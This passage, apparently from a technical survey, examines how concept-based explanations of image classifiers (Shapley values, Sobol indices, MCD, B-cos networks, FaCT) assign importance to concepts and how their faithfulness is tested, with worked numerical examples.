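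This result follows from the axioms. Additivity splits the value into a head part and a grass part. The grass is a dummy in the head part, so symmetry and efficiency divide the 0.6 equally between the two head concepts. With six redundant head concepts, each would get 0.1, and the grass would rank first.

Adding the duplicates' scores recovers 0.6 here, but this fails when concepts interact. Suppose the model needs both head and grass, and the pair is worth 1, so each gets 1/2. If the head is split into two duplicate concepts, either of which is enough, the grass completes the pair unless it joins first, so it gets 2/3. Each head concept gets 1/6, and the head's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

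Real dictionaries contain such duplicates, as feature splitting in sparse autoencoders shows. *CE-FAM* (2025) describes a case in WWW, a method that attaches concepts to single neurons and approximates their Shapley values. For one photograph, several ResNet50 neurons stood for "fish" and highlighted similar regions. *CE-FAM* avoids this by linking one concept to several neurons.

Yeh and colleagues removed one of any two concepts whose directions had a dot product above 0.95, an angle of less than about 18 degrees. This removes concepts that point in nearly the same direction, but not those that carry the same information in different directions. "Long ears" and "whiskers" could have nearly perpendicular directions and still be redundant, because either is enough to recognize a rabbit.

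Another remedy is the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for grouped players. It considers only orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. In the example where the model needs both head and grass, it gives 1/4 to each half of the head and 1/2 to the grass, so the head's total stays at 1/2. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) applies this idea to images. The result depends on the grouping, which someone has to choose.

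### What it means to remove a concept

A trained network needs a complete input, so the analyst must put something in the place of an absent concept. This replacement is the baseline, and several kinds are in use:

- A constant colour such as grey or black covers the region, and the network processes an image with a hole in it.
- Inpainting fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings. Some researchers use the word differently. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, by Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), it means fading the pixels towards a constant value.
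- Setting a concept's strength to zero removes its direction from the reconstruction, which the head then processes.
- Averaging replaces the strength with values from many other images and takes the mean of the model's outputs.

Setting a concept's strength to zero removes its contribution with NMF, but not always with PCA. In the earlier PCA example, one direction measured ears minus fur. For the image with only ears, setting the strength of that direction to zero gives the activation of the mixture, which adds fur instead of removing ears.

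ConceptSHAP needs no baseline because it is defined by refitting the small network to each subset of concepts. However, like the completeness score it divides among the concepts, it can give credit to concepts that the head does not use.

Each of the other replacements can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label images "dog" when they contain many random black pixels. The scores for a photograph of a dog would depend heavily on how the model treats black pixels. In the extreme case, the probability of "dog" stays high however much of the photograph an analyst hides, so every region scores close to zero.

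*Hide and Seek* (2026) reduces this problem by leaving out images with poor masks, such as masks that hide the entire image. It compares the prediction with and without a concept and averages the difference over many images. But it hides one concept at a time, so in the rabbit example it would score all three concepts at zero.

### Staying close to the data

The region of input space that real data occupy is often called the data manifold. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compare two ways of averaging over absent features. With $x_S$ for the features that stay and $x'_{\bar S}$ for the replacements, the two values are

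$$v_{\mathrm{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\mathrm{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x'\mid x_S)}\big[f(x')\big].$$

The off-manifold version replaces the removed features with values from any data point, so it may combine a rabbit's ears with a car's wheels. The on-manifold version uses only data points that match the remaining features.

Frye and colleagues tested off-manifold and on-manifold explanations on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all features followed the same hidden value. In the rest, the first five followed the opposite value, and a detector learned to flag these points as outliers. A correct explanation gives those five features the highest scores. The off-manifold explanation failed to do so in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with more noise, because mixing data points created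 new outliers. The on-manifold explanation was wrong far less often.

Off-manifold scores can also hide what a model relies on. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it so that its output hardly changed when they altered only the person's recorded sex. The original and adjusted networks made the same prediction on 98.5% of the data, but the off-manifold score for sex fell to zero. The on-manifold scores remained similar because other features still carried the same information.

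That is a strength for some questions but not for others. Suppose half of a set of photographs contain both ears and grass, the other half contain neither, and the model's output is 1 for ears and 0 otherwise. For a photograph with both, the off-manifold scores are 0.5 for the ears and 0 for the grass. On the manifold, grass implies ears, so $v_{\mathrm{on}}(\{\text{grass}\})$ is 1, while the value of the empty set is 0.5. Each concept then gets 0.25, although the grass has no effect on the model's output. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because the grass adds value in $v_{\mathrm{on}}$.

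Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics criticize on-manifold scores for this reason in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). Their alternative, ManifoldShap, mixes data points as the off-manifold version does but discards combinations outside a chosen region of plausible inputs. If 5% of the photographs show grass without ears and another 5% show ears without grass, all combinations are plausible, and ManifoldShap gives the grass zero, whereas the on-manifold score would be 0.2. But if grass never occurs without ears, ManifoldShap must discard that combination, and the grass gets 0.25 again. A method that stays within the data cannot distinguish the two concepts in this case, because the data contain no example that separates them.

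On-manifold scores also take a lot of computation. Frye and colleagues train either a generative model to fill in the missing features or a surrogate to predict the model's average output from the visible ones. On handwritten digits, the surrogate's mean squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for the generative model and 0.045 for off-manifold mixing. This error cannot reach zero because part of an image does not determine the model's output. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model, but each new model requires its own surrogate. Taufiq and colleagues consider training such a surrogate harder than training the model itself.

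The features in these experiments were columns in data tables or pixels in small images of digits. There are fewer concept strengths than pixels, so their joint distribution should be easier to learn, but an analyst would have to refit it for every dictionary.

### The number of subsets

A set of $m$ concepts has $2^m$ subsets. Ten concepts have 1,024, CRAFT's 25 have about 34 million, and the 53 animal concepts have about nine quadrillion. Exact calculation is therefore possible only for short lists, and most methods use a sample of the subsets.

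The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the concepts and average each concept's marginal contributions. Each order takes $m+1$ evaluations and gives one marginal contribution per concept. If a concept's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error after $K$ orders is $s/\sqrt{K}$. With $s = 0.2$, the standard error is 0.02 after 100 orders and 0.002 after 10,000.

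$s$ is at most 1 for probabilities, so 50,000 independent samples per region would keep EAC's standard error below 0.005. The surrogate's mismatch with the model is then likely to be the larger problem, and more samples can't reduce it.

Sun and colleagues average the sampled contributions equally but do not explain how they draw the subsets. The average estimates the Shapley value if they first draw the subset's size uniformly and then draw a random subset of that size. If they instead include each region with a probability of one half, the average estimates a different score, the Banzhaf value. For the rabbit head, the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25 and so violate efficiency.

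Yeh and colleagues use KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to the values of sampled subsets of concepts. The weights make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values when the sample covers every subset. Strictly speaking, ConceptSHAP requires training a new network to find the value of each subset, which takes far more computation than running the model. Differences in how well these networks train also add to the sampling error.

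### Sobol indices in CRAFT

CRAFT does not use Shapley values. It scores concepts with Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis and measure how much of the variation in an output each input causes. Fel and colleagues multiply each concept strength by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation and run the head to get an output $Y$. With $M_{\sim i}$ for the multipliers of all the other concepts, the total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

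$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance when the analyst fixes all the other concepts and varies only the one being scored, so it is zero for a concept the model does not use.

Suppose the head is linear, and at full strength the ears add 3 to a logit and the grass subtracts 1. Variance scales with the square of each effect, so the Sobol indices are 9/10 and 1/10, while the Shapley values with a zero baseline are 3 and −1. The Sobol indices exaggerate the difference in size and would be the same if the grass added 1, so someone investigating a mistake couldn't tell from them whether the grass supported or opposed the prediction.

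Interactions also count more than once in the total indices. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which derives the indices for concepts, defines a concept's total index as the sum over all groups of concepts that include it. If the output is the product of two multipliers, each multiplier alone accounts for 3/7 of the variance and their interaction for 1/7. Both total indices include the whole interaction, so each is 4/7 and they sum to 8/7.

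Shapley effects combine the two approaches by using the variance that a set of inputs explains as the value in Shapley's formula. For independent inputs, *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that each input gets the variance it explains alone plus an equal share of every interaction it is part of. In the product example, this gives 3/7 + 1/14 = 1/2 each. Shapley effects add up to the total variance and are never negative (*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, 2017), so they do not restore the sign either.

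Splitting the variance into separate effects and interactions requires independent inputs, which CRAFT provides by drawing the multipliers independently. But this also creates combinations that no photograph contains, such as a rabbit's ears at full strength with almost no fur, so Sobol indices have the same problem with unrealistic inputs as off-manifold Shapley values.

Fel and colleagues tested the indices on more than 100,000 images by removing and adding concepts in order of importance. The logit changed faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices, because it sets concept strengths to zero, much as the random multipliers do, while TCAV measures the effect of tiny steps. It also does not show whether Shapley values would have done better. Bhusal and colleagues rely on this result to use Sobol indices instead of TCAV in FACE.

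### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work changes the players, the model or the rule for dividing the value. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) changes the players by breaking an image into a hierarchy of shapes, each described by its scale, geometry and signed contribution to the prediction. These descriptions give a common vocabulary for comparing images, which SAM's regions lack. The paper reports strong insertion and deletion results on five datasets and three network designs, and people in a user study preferred its explanations to standard heatmaps. However, a shape's geometry does not identify what it depicts, so a person still has to recognize it as, for example, an ear.

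*PiCo* (2026) uses physical concepts to explain models for satellite and other geographic data. It fits a second classifier on the concept scores alone, then computes Shapley values for that classifier, replacing absent concepts with values from training examples. It uses Shapley values because a concept that separates the classes poorly by itself can still matter in combination with others. As with EAC's surrogate, the Shapley values describe the second classifier and apply to the original model only as far as the two agree.

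*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) replaces the Shapley value with the least core, another rule from game theory, to explain images with distracting surroundings. The least core also divides the full value, but it chooses scores that minimize the largest amount by which any subset's total score falls short of what that subset is worth alone. The paper applies it to pixels with a fixed baseline, so a baseline must still be chosen. The least core does not solve the problem of duplicates either. With two redundant head concepts worth 0.6 and grass worth 0.3, it gives 0.3 to each of the three concepts, as the Shapley value does.

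## When concept scores add up to the model's output

Shapley values always add up to the value they divide, but calculating them exactly for $m$ concepts takes $2^m$ runs of the head. Several simpler rules need only one run per concept or a single gradient. If the output is a linear function of the concept strengths, their scores equal the Shapley values and so also add up. Otherwise the rules can give different scores, and these may sum to much more or less than the output.

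### Insertion, occlusion and gradient times input

The rules work on the function $\gamma$, which rebuilds the activation from the concept strengths $u$ and applies the head to it. Its value when every strength is zero is the baseline, $b = \gamma(0)$. Kůr and colleagues compare three ways to score concept $i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Insertion:} &\quad \gamma(u_{\{i\}}) - b \\
\text{Occlusion:} &\quad \gamma(u) - \gamma(u_{-i}) \\
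\text{Gradient times input:} &\quad u_i\,\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial u_i}(u)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $u_{\{i\}}$ keeps the strength of concept $i$ and sets all other strengths to zero, while $u_{-i}$ sets only the strength of concept $i$ to zero. Insertion therefore measures what concept $i$ adds on its own, and occlusion measures what the output loses without it. Gradient times input multiplies the concept's strength by the rate at which the output changes with that strength.

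Suppose the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of concept directions, possibly plus a constant, and the head is linear with weights $w$. Then

$$\gamma(u) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i = w \cdot v_i.$$

Insertion gives $(b + \alpha_i u_i) - b = \alpha_i u_i$. In occlusion, the baseline and the other concepts appear in both terms and cancel, leaving $\alpha_i u_i$. The derivative is $\alpha_i$, so gradient times input gives the same score. The Shapley value with a zero baseline is also $\alpha_i u_i$, because adding concept $i$ changes the output by that amount whichever other concepts are present. The scores add up to $\gamma(u) - b$.

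For example, suppose the weights $\alpha$ are 2 for "ears" and −1 for "grass", the strengths are 1.5 and 1, and the bias is 0.5. Every rule gives the ears a score of 3 and the grass a score of −1. These scores and the bias add up to a "rabbit" logit of 2.5.

The main extraction methods all have such decoders, so whether the scores add up depends on the head. If the extraction method first subtracts the average activation, as PCA usually does, the baseline $b$ is the logit of the average activation rather than the classifier's own bias, and the scores explain only how the image differs from the average.

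### When concepts interact

Now suppose the output is the product of two strengths, $u_1 u_2$, and both strengths are 1. The output is 1 and the baseline is 0. Either concept alone gives 0, so insertion scores both at 0. Removing either concept lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion scores both at 1. The derivative with respect to each strength is the other strength, so gradient times input is also 1 for both. The Shapley value averages each concept's contribution over the two orders in which the concepts can be added, which gives each concept 0.5.

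The table also shows a head for which either concept is enough, $u_1 + u_2 - u_1u_2$, which outputs 1 too.

| Rule | Both concepts needed | Either concept enough |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Only the Shapley values sum to the output, but they are the same for both heads, so they don't show how the concepts interact. Comparing insertion scores with occlusion scores shows this. The concepts must be present together to affect the output if the insertion scores are lower, and can replace each other if the insertion scores are higher.

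Requiring the scores to add up does not determine them either. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from zero to the actual strengths, then multiplies each average by the corresponding strength. For a smooth head, these scores always add up. For the product, they are also 0.5 and 0.5. But if the output is $u_1^2u_2$, with both strengths equal to 1, integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values are still 0.5 and 0.5.

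Softmax creates interactions even when the head is linear. Suppose "hare" is the only other class, with a logit of 0.5 that does not depend on ears or grass. The "rabbit" logit of 2.5 gives a probability of 0.88, and the baseline logit of 0.5 gives 0.50. The table shows how the rules divide the probability.

| Rule | Ears | Grass | Baseline plus scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.45 | −0.23 | 0.72 |
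| Occlusion | 0.61 | −0.07 | 1.04 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| Shapley value | 0.53 | −0.15 | 0.88 |

The occlusion scores add up to 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. The curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens near 1, so removing the grass hardly raises the probability, although it raises the logit by a full unit. Scores for the logit avoid this problem, but they do not explain why the model predicted "rabbit" rather than "hare". To explain that, an analyst can score the difference between the two logits, which is linear whenever both logits are.

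### Fidelity error and additivity error

Even when the scores on $\gamma$ and the bias add up exactly, they give the output of the reconstructed model, which applies the head to the reconstruction instead of the original activation. If the dictionary misses a part of the rabbit's activation that adds 0.7 to the logit, the original model outputs 3.2, but the scores of 3 and −1 and the bias still add up to 2.5.

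Kůr and colleagues separate the two possible causes of a mismatch. Let $f$ be the original model, $\hat f$ the reconstructed one and $f_\varphi$ the baseline plus the sum of the scores. With RMSE for the root-mean-square difference over the images,

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{RMSE}(f, f_\varphi)}_{\text{attribution error}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathrm{RMSE}(f, \hat f)}_{\text{fidelity error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat f, f_\varphi)}_{\text{additivity error}}.$$

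This follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance from the original output to the sum cannot exceed the distance from the original output to the reconstructed output plus the distance from the reconstructed output to the sum. With a linear decoder and a linear head, the additivity error is zero, so the attribution error equals the fidelity error, and the reconstruction bound described earlier limits both.

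In their test on ResNet-50, the four methods with linear decoders had an additivity error below 0.00002, which is due to rounding. The fidelity error was still large with at most 50 concepts, so the scores added up almost perfectly to an output that was often far from the original model's.

### The curvature bound

When $\gamma$ is not linear, the additivity error depends on how strongly it curves. Kůr and colleagues limit it for all three rules by

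$$\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat f, f_\varphi) \le M\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x)\rVert^4}.$$

The gradient of $\gamma$ changes by at most $M$ times the distance between any two points. The bound assumes that such a finite $M$ exists and that $\gamma$ is differentiable on an open region. This region must contain the line segments from zero to the full strengths, from zero to each single concept, and from the full strengths to the same strengths without one concept. The average of $\lVert u\rVert^4$ must also be finite.

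The proof compares $\gamma$ with a linear function that has the same value at zero. Over a distance $d$, a linear approximation to $\gamma$ is off by at most $Md^2/2$. The error is therefore at most $M\lVert u\rVert^2/2$ for the full set of strengths and at most $Mu_i^2/2$ for each single concept. The single-concept errors add up to at most $M\lVert u\rVert^2/2$, so the sum of the scores can miss the output by at most $M\lVert u\rVert^2$ for one image. Averaging over the images gives the bound. For the product of two strengths, $M$ is 1 and $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is 2, so the bound is 2, while all three rules miss the output by 1.

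The gap was much wider in the experiment, where the researchers used an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder. The total limit on the attribution error, including the fidelity error, was between about 1,700 and 2,700, or 260 to 700 times the attribution error they measured. The additivity error was at most 4.5. Logits are rarely larger than a few dozen, so a limit in the thousands is useless for them.

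The test also does not strictly meet the bound's assumptions. The decoder contains a ReLU, whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite $M$ exists. The researchers estimated $M$ by sampling points, and the bound varied by up to 40% between random seeds. The same problem affects any head with ReLUs, including the later layers of most convolutional networks.

Gradient times input had the smallest additivity error, between 0.06 and 0.25, compared with 0.8 to 4.5 for the other two rules. This is probably because a ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output when its input doubles. For any function with this property, gradient times input adds up exactly to the output, and small constant terms cause only small errors.

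A smaller additivity error did not always bring the sum of the concept scores closer to the original model's output. With 50 concepts after the last convolutional stage, the additivity error was 4.20 for occlusion and 0.06 for gradient times input. Occlusion still had an attribution error about 30% lower, apparently because its additivity error partly cancelled the reconstruction error. An analyst who checks only whether the scores add up to the original output could mistake two errors that cancel for an accurate explanation.

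### MCD's exact sum

MCD removes the fidelity error by keeping the part of the activation that its concepts do not cover. Its subspaces and the residual together rebuild the activation exactly, so a linear head gives

$$s_c - b_c = \sum_i w \cdot a^{(i)} + w \cdot a^{\perp},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the part of the pooled activation in the subspace of concept $i$, and $a^\perp$ is the residual. Each dot product is a score. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* also applies the formula at every position in the feature map before pooling. This gives each concept a heatmap of its effect on the logit, and the heatmaps for all concepts and the residual add up to the class activation map.

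Unlike MCD's concept strengths, the scores depend on the direction of $a^{(i)}$ as well as its length. For example, "fur" might cover two channels, with weights of 1 and −1. Two kinds of fur, with parts (3, 0) and (0, 3), would then both have strength 3 but contribute 3 and −3 to the logit.

The residual makes the sum exact. For example, suppose the activation is (4, 1, 2), the class weights are (0.5, 1, −1), and "ears" covers the first channel and "fur" the second. The ears contribute 2, the fur 1 and the residual −2, for a total of 1. Without the residual, the scores would add up to 3. The covered share of the weight vector, $\eta$, is about 0.56, but it ignores the activation, so it does not show that the residual matters as much as the ears for this image.

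An exact sum is evidence about the concepts only to the extent that the residual contributes little. Randomly chosen subspaces with a residual would also give an exact sum, and so would an explanation with no concepts, in which the residual contains the entire activation. *MCD* therefore overstates what the exact sum shows when it presents it as a guarantee that the concepts relate to the model's reasoning.

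The formula also relies on the head being linear. At an earlier layer, the subspaces and residual still rebuild the activation exactly, so the fidelity error remains zero. But later layers can combine the concepts non-linearly, so the scores may not add up to the model's output.

### Deletion, insertion and μFidelity

Apart from checking the sum, an analyst can test whether scores predict what happens when concepts are missing. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues adapt three tests from research on heatmaps:

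- Concept deletion sets the strengths to zero one after another, starting with the highest-scoring concept, and records the output after each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better.
- Concept insertion, which is a test and not the scoring rule of the same name, starts with every strength at zero and restores the highest-scoring concepts first. Here a larger area is better.
- Concept μFidelity removes random sets with a fixed number of concepts. It measures the correlation between the total score of each set and the drop in output, so 1 is the best possible result.

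They prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal for all three tests when the concepts come from the penultimate layer and the output is a logit. RISE scores a concept by keeping it at full strength and averaging the output over random reductions of the other concepts' strengths.

With a linear head, each concept contributes a fixed amount, $\alpha_i u_i$, to the logit, so deleting concept $i$ lowers the logit by that amount regardless of which concepts have already been removed. Deleting the concepts with the largest contributions first therefore keeps the logit as low as possible at every step, which gives the smallest possible area under the deletion curve. The same argument in reverse covers insertion. Fel and colleagues prove this with matroids, a mathematical structure for problems in which taking the best option at each step gives the best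 overall result.

Suppose the contributions are 3 for ears, 0.5 for fur and −1 for grass, and the bias is 0.5, so the logit is 3. Deleting the concepts in that order takes the logit to 0, −0.5 and then 0.5. Sobol indices don't account for sign, so they would rank grass above fur because its effect is larger. Deleting in the Sobol order would take the logit to 0, 1 and then 0.5, which gives a larger area under the curve.

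For μFidelity, the drop in the logit is exactly the sum of the removed contributions. If the scores equal the contributions, the correlation is 1. It is also 1 if every score is the contribution multiplied by the same positive number, plus a constant, as with RISE. (The paper's appendix gives half the contribution as the score for integrated gradients. The full contribution follows from the rule's definition, but the factor makes no difference to the theorem.)

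The theorem does not cover every common rule. The plain gradient, which TCAV uses, equals the weight $\alpha_i$ at this layer and does not depend on the concept's strength. It would rank a concept with a weight of 2 and a strength of 0.1 above one with a weight of 1 and a strength of 3, although the first contributes 0.2 to the logit and the second contributes 3. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies with noise added to the strengths, gives every concept zero because the gradient of a linear head is constant. Shapley values with a zero baseline are optimal because they equal the contributions.

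These scores are specific to each image, so they can also show which concept contributes most to each prediction. Fel and colleagues used integrated gradients for this. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel had the highest score in 90% of the images. Among the images where "a pile of round, yellow objects" scored highest, the network's accuracy was only 40%. The scores also suggest that the network misclassified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

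### Why an optimal score can still mislead

The theorem holds for any dictionary, so a perfect result does not show that the concepts are the right ones. In an earlier example, two dictionaries rebuilt the activation (2, 1) exactly. Suppose the head adds the two channels. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the concepts contribute 2 and 1 to the output. With (2, 1) and (1, 2), they contribute 3 and 0, so one concept gets all the credit. Both dictionaries get the best possible result on all three tests.

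The tests also treat a concept as absent when its strength is zero, as occlusion does. If an analyst instead replaced each strength with its average over many images, the effect of removing a concept would be $\alpha_i$ times the difference between its strength and that average. A concept with a positive weight could then have a negative effect if it were weaker than average, and the ranking could change.

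Finally, the tests run on the reconstructed model, so they cannot detect information that the dictionary leaves out. An explanation could pass all three perfectly even if the original model relied mainly on that information.

Fel and colleagues ran the tests with eight rules at four depths of a ResNet50, and the results generally improved closer to the output. They take this as a reason to explain the last layer, but the head is simpler there, so the effect of a deletion is easier to predict with any rule. Most of the network's computation takes place before that layer, so the better results do not show that its concepts are more faithful to the whole network.

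### B-cos networks

A different way to get an exact sum is to change the network. Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaces the linear operations in standard architectures with a B-cos transform. If $\hat w$ is a weight vector of length 1 and $x$ is the input to a unit, the output is

$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x, \hat w)\rvert^{B-1}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and smaller otherwise. With $B = 2$, the weights (1, 0) and the input (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, the output is 5. This equals the input's length and is the highest output that weights of length 1 can give. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task.

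For each input, multiplying the weights by the cosine factor gives new weights that can be treated as fixed. The unit's output is then a weighted sum of its inputs, without a constant. In the first example, the new weights are (0.6, 0), and the output is $0.6 \times 3 + 0 \times 4 = 1.8$. Multiplying these new weight matrices across successive layers gives a single matrix that reproduces the entire network's output exactly for that image. The matrix changes with the image. Researchers call this property dynamic linearity.

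*B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, notes that ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting. But their weights generally do not line up with the input in the same way. Böhle reports that B-cos versions of common networks perform about as well as the originals on ImageNet and that their weights provide clear visual explanations.

Contributions that sum exactly to the output still do not show what would happen if an input were missing. In the example, the second entry of the input contributes 0, but setting it to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because the remaining input points in exactly the same direction as the weights. The Shapley values, 2.4 and −0.6, also sum to 1.8. B-cos contributions exactly decompose the weighted sum for this input, but they treat the cosine factor as fixed, even though it also depends on the input.

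### FaCT

*FaCT* trains a sparse autoencoder on one layer of an already trained B-cos network and then inserts it permanently, so the later layers receive only the reconstruction. The model in use now includes the autoencoder, which removes the fidelity error by definition. The information that the autoencoder loses instead changes the model's own predictions.

The later layers are dynamically linear, so each logit is an exact sum of concept contributions, even when the autoencoder sits several layers before the output. The autoencoder has no constant terms, and its ReLU only multiplies each value by 0 or 1, so each concept's total strength is also an exact sum of pixel contributions. The same calculation shows how much a concept in an early layer contributes to one in a later layer. In one image of a school bus, an early concept for yellow accounts for 4.3% of the "school bus" logit, and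 an early concept for curves accounts for 2.9% of the strength of a later "wheel" concept.

The researchers built FaCT versions of a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network) and a vision transformer, with dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. On ImageNet, accuracy was less than 3% below that of the original B-cos networks, although the two versions of a network may still give different answers for individual images. FaCT adds little computation. Classifying 50,000 images with DenseNet-121 took 108 to 112 seconds instead of 104.

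All classes share the dictionary, which helps explain why the model confuses two classes. When it classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for the ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while other concepts contributed to only one. In a CRAFT explanation of the same photograph, both classes had a concept that looked like the floor, but nothing linked the two concepts.

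The researchers also tested the contributions with concept deletion on 400 images. Removing concepts in order of their FaCT contributions lowered the top logit and the accuracy faster than ordering them by gradients or Sobol indices. The comparison with Sobol indices is not entirely fair, because with so many concepts the researchers used only 4 of the 32 sampling designs that CRAFT uses, which still took more than 32,000 runs per image.

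Deleting just a few concepts at an early layer sharply reduced accuracy. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that they represent the average activation. Other autoencoders can store the average in a constant, but FaCT has no such constant, so the average appears as concepts. Such concepts can receive large contributions without helping to distinguish images. When the researchers kept them from being deleted, FaCT's contributions still gave the best ranking.

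### How consistent and understandable FaCT's concepts are

To test whether a concept responds to similar things in different images, the researchers propose the C²-score. They use DINOv2 to compute a feature vector for every pixel and average these vectors with the concept's pixel map as weights. This gives one vector $e_k(x)$ for concept $k$ in image $x$. The score compares these vectors across images:

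$$C^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\;\sum_{x \ne x'} s_k(x)\,s_k(x')\cos\big(e_k(x), e_k(x')\big) - C_{\text{rand}}.$$

Here $s_k(x)$ is the image's share of the concept's total strength, and $C_{\text{rand}}$ is the result for random pixel maps. Subtracting $C_{\text{rand}}$ corrects for the resemblance that images of one class already have to each other. Random maps scored about 0.40 within a class but only 0.0005 across all of ImageNet, so without the correction, methods with separate dictionaries for each class would have a large advantage.

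In the last block of a B-cos ResNet-50, the C²-score was 0.09 for the channels and 0.37 for FaCT's concepts. In the third of four blocks of DenseNet-121, the scores were 0.11 and 0.39. FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than CRAFT's. But the score depends partly on the pixel maps, so some of this difference may come from FaCT's sharper maps. FaCT traces each concept back to individual pixels, while the researchers enlarged CRAFT's coarse maps of concept strengths to the size of the image. The score uses DINOv2 to measure similarity, and the classifier may group images differently.

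In the user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable DenseNet-121 concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The study used 100 early and 100 late concepts, chosen at random, and 60 channels of the original B-cos network for comparison. Each question showed the ten images that activated a concept most. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels at both depths. Their ratings of the late concepts also agreed to some extent with the C²-score. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers and above 0.4 for 33.

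The researchers also showed each FaCT concept to one group with pixel maps and to another without. The maps raised the ratings, by about half a point on average for early concepts. The published comparison covers concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. With about four people per group, some of those low averages must have been due to chance, and a second group would tend to rate the same concepts higher even without maps, so the maps' own effect may be smaller than half a point. The study compared FaCT only with single channels, not with CRAFT or another method that extracts concepts.

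The exact sum does not make the dictionary unique. When the researchers trained autoencoders with different sparsity levels on the same layer of DenseNet-121, the average similarity of matched concepts was 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at a late one. Each autoencoder gives a different FaCT model, whose output is an exact sum of contributions from somewhat different concepts.

To give exact explanations, FaCT needs a model built for the purpose. If a hospital already uses an ordinary ResNet-50, FaCT cannot explain that network's past decisions. The hospital would have to replace it with a B-cos network, insert an autoencoder and check the accuracy again, and the explanations would apply only to the new model.

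## Testing faithfulness by experiment

FaCT's explanations are exact because its concepts are part of the model. An ordinary network's explanation is separate from the network, so researchers have to test whether the two agree. In the deletion tests described earlier, they remove the highest-scoring concepts and record how far the output falls. In a surrogate test, they leave the image and the activation unchanged and pass the explanation to a simpler function, called the surrogate. They then measure how closely the surrogate's result matches the model's output.

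Deletion mainly tests how the scores rank the concepts. Importance scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same deletion curve as scores of 300, 2 and 1, because the concepts disappear in the same order. A surrogate that uses the scores as weights would give very different predictions in the two cases.

### A different measure for every method

In work presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, Kumar and Ahuja compared the papers that introduced the main extraction methods. Each paper evaluated its method with its own measure. The table includes CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, and scores them with gradients.

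| Method | What the test does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Covers the concept's pixels with grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Inpaints the concept's pixels | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Masks the concept's pixels inside the network | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Covers the concept's pixels with grey | Number of classes that lose more than 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Sets the model weights linked to the concept to zero | Accuracy |
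| CRAFT | Sets the concept's strength to zero and rebuilds the activation | The class logit |
| ICE | Rebuilds the activation from all the concepts | Relative error in the true class's logit, and how often the top answer stays the same |
| ConceptSHAP | Rebuilds the activation with a small trained network | Accuracy relative to the model's, corrected for guessing |

Results from different rows cannot be compared. Later papers have run older methods on their own tests, as Grobrügge and colleagues did with ACE and MCD, but that doesn't show whether the tests are any good. The practice continues in 2026 with *ConEx*, which compares its method with ACE, ICE and MCD by concept deletion and insertion, and adds two new metrics for its concept directions.

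### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable and leave them out of their benchmark. They raise two problems already discussed for Shapley values. No common baseline is sure to remove a concept completely without affecting others, and deletion can produce inputs or activations unlike any in the data.

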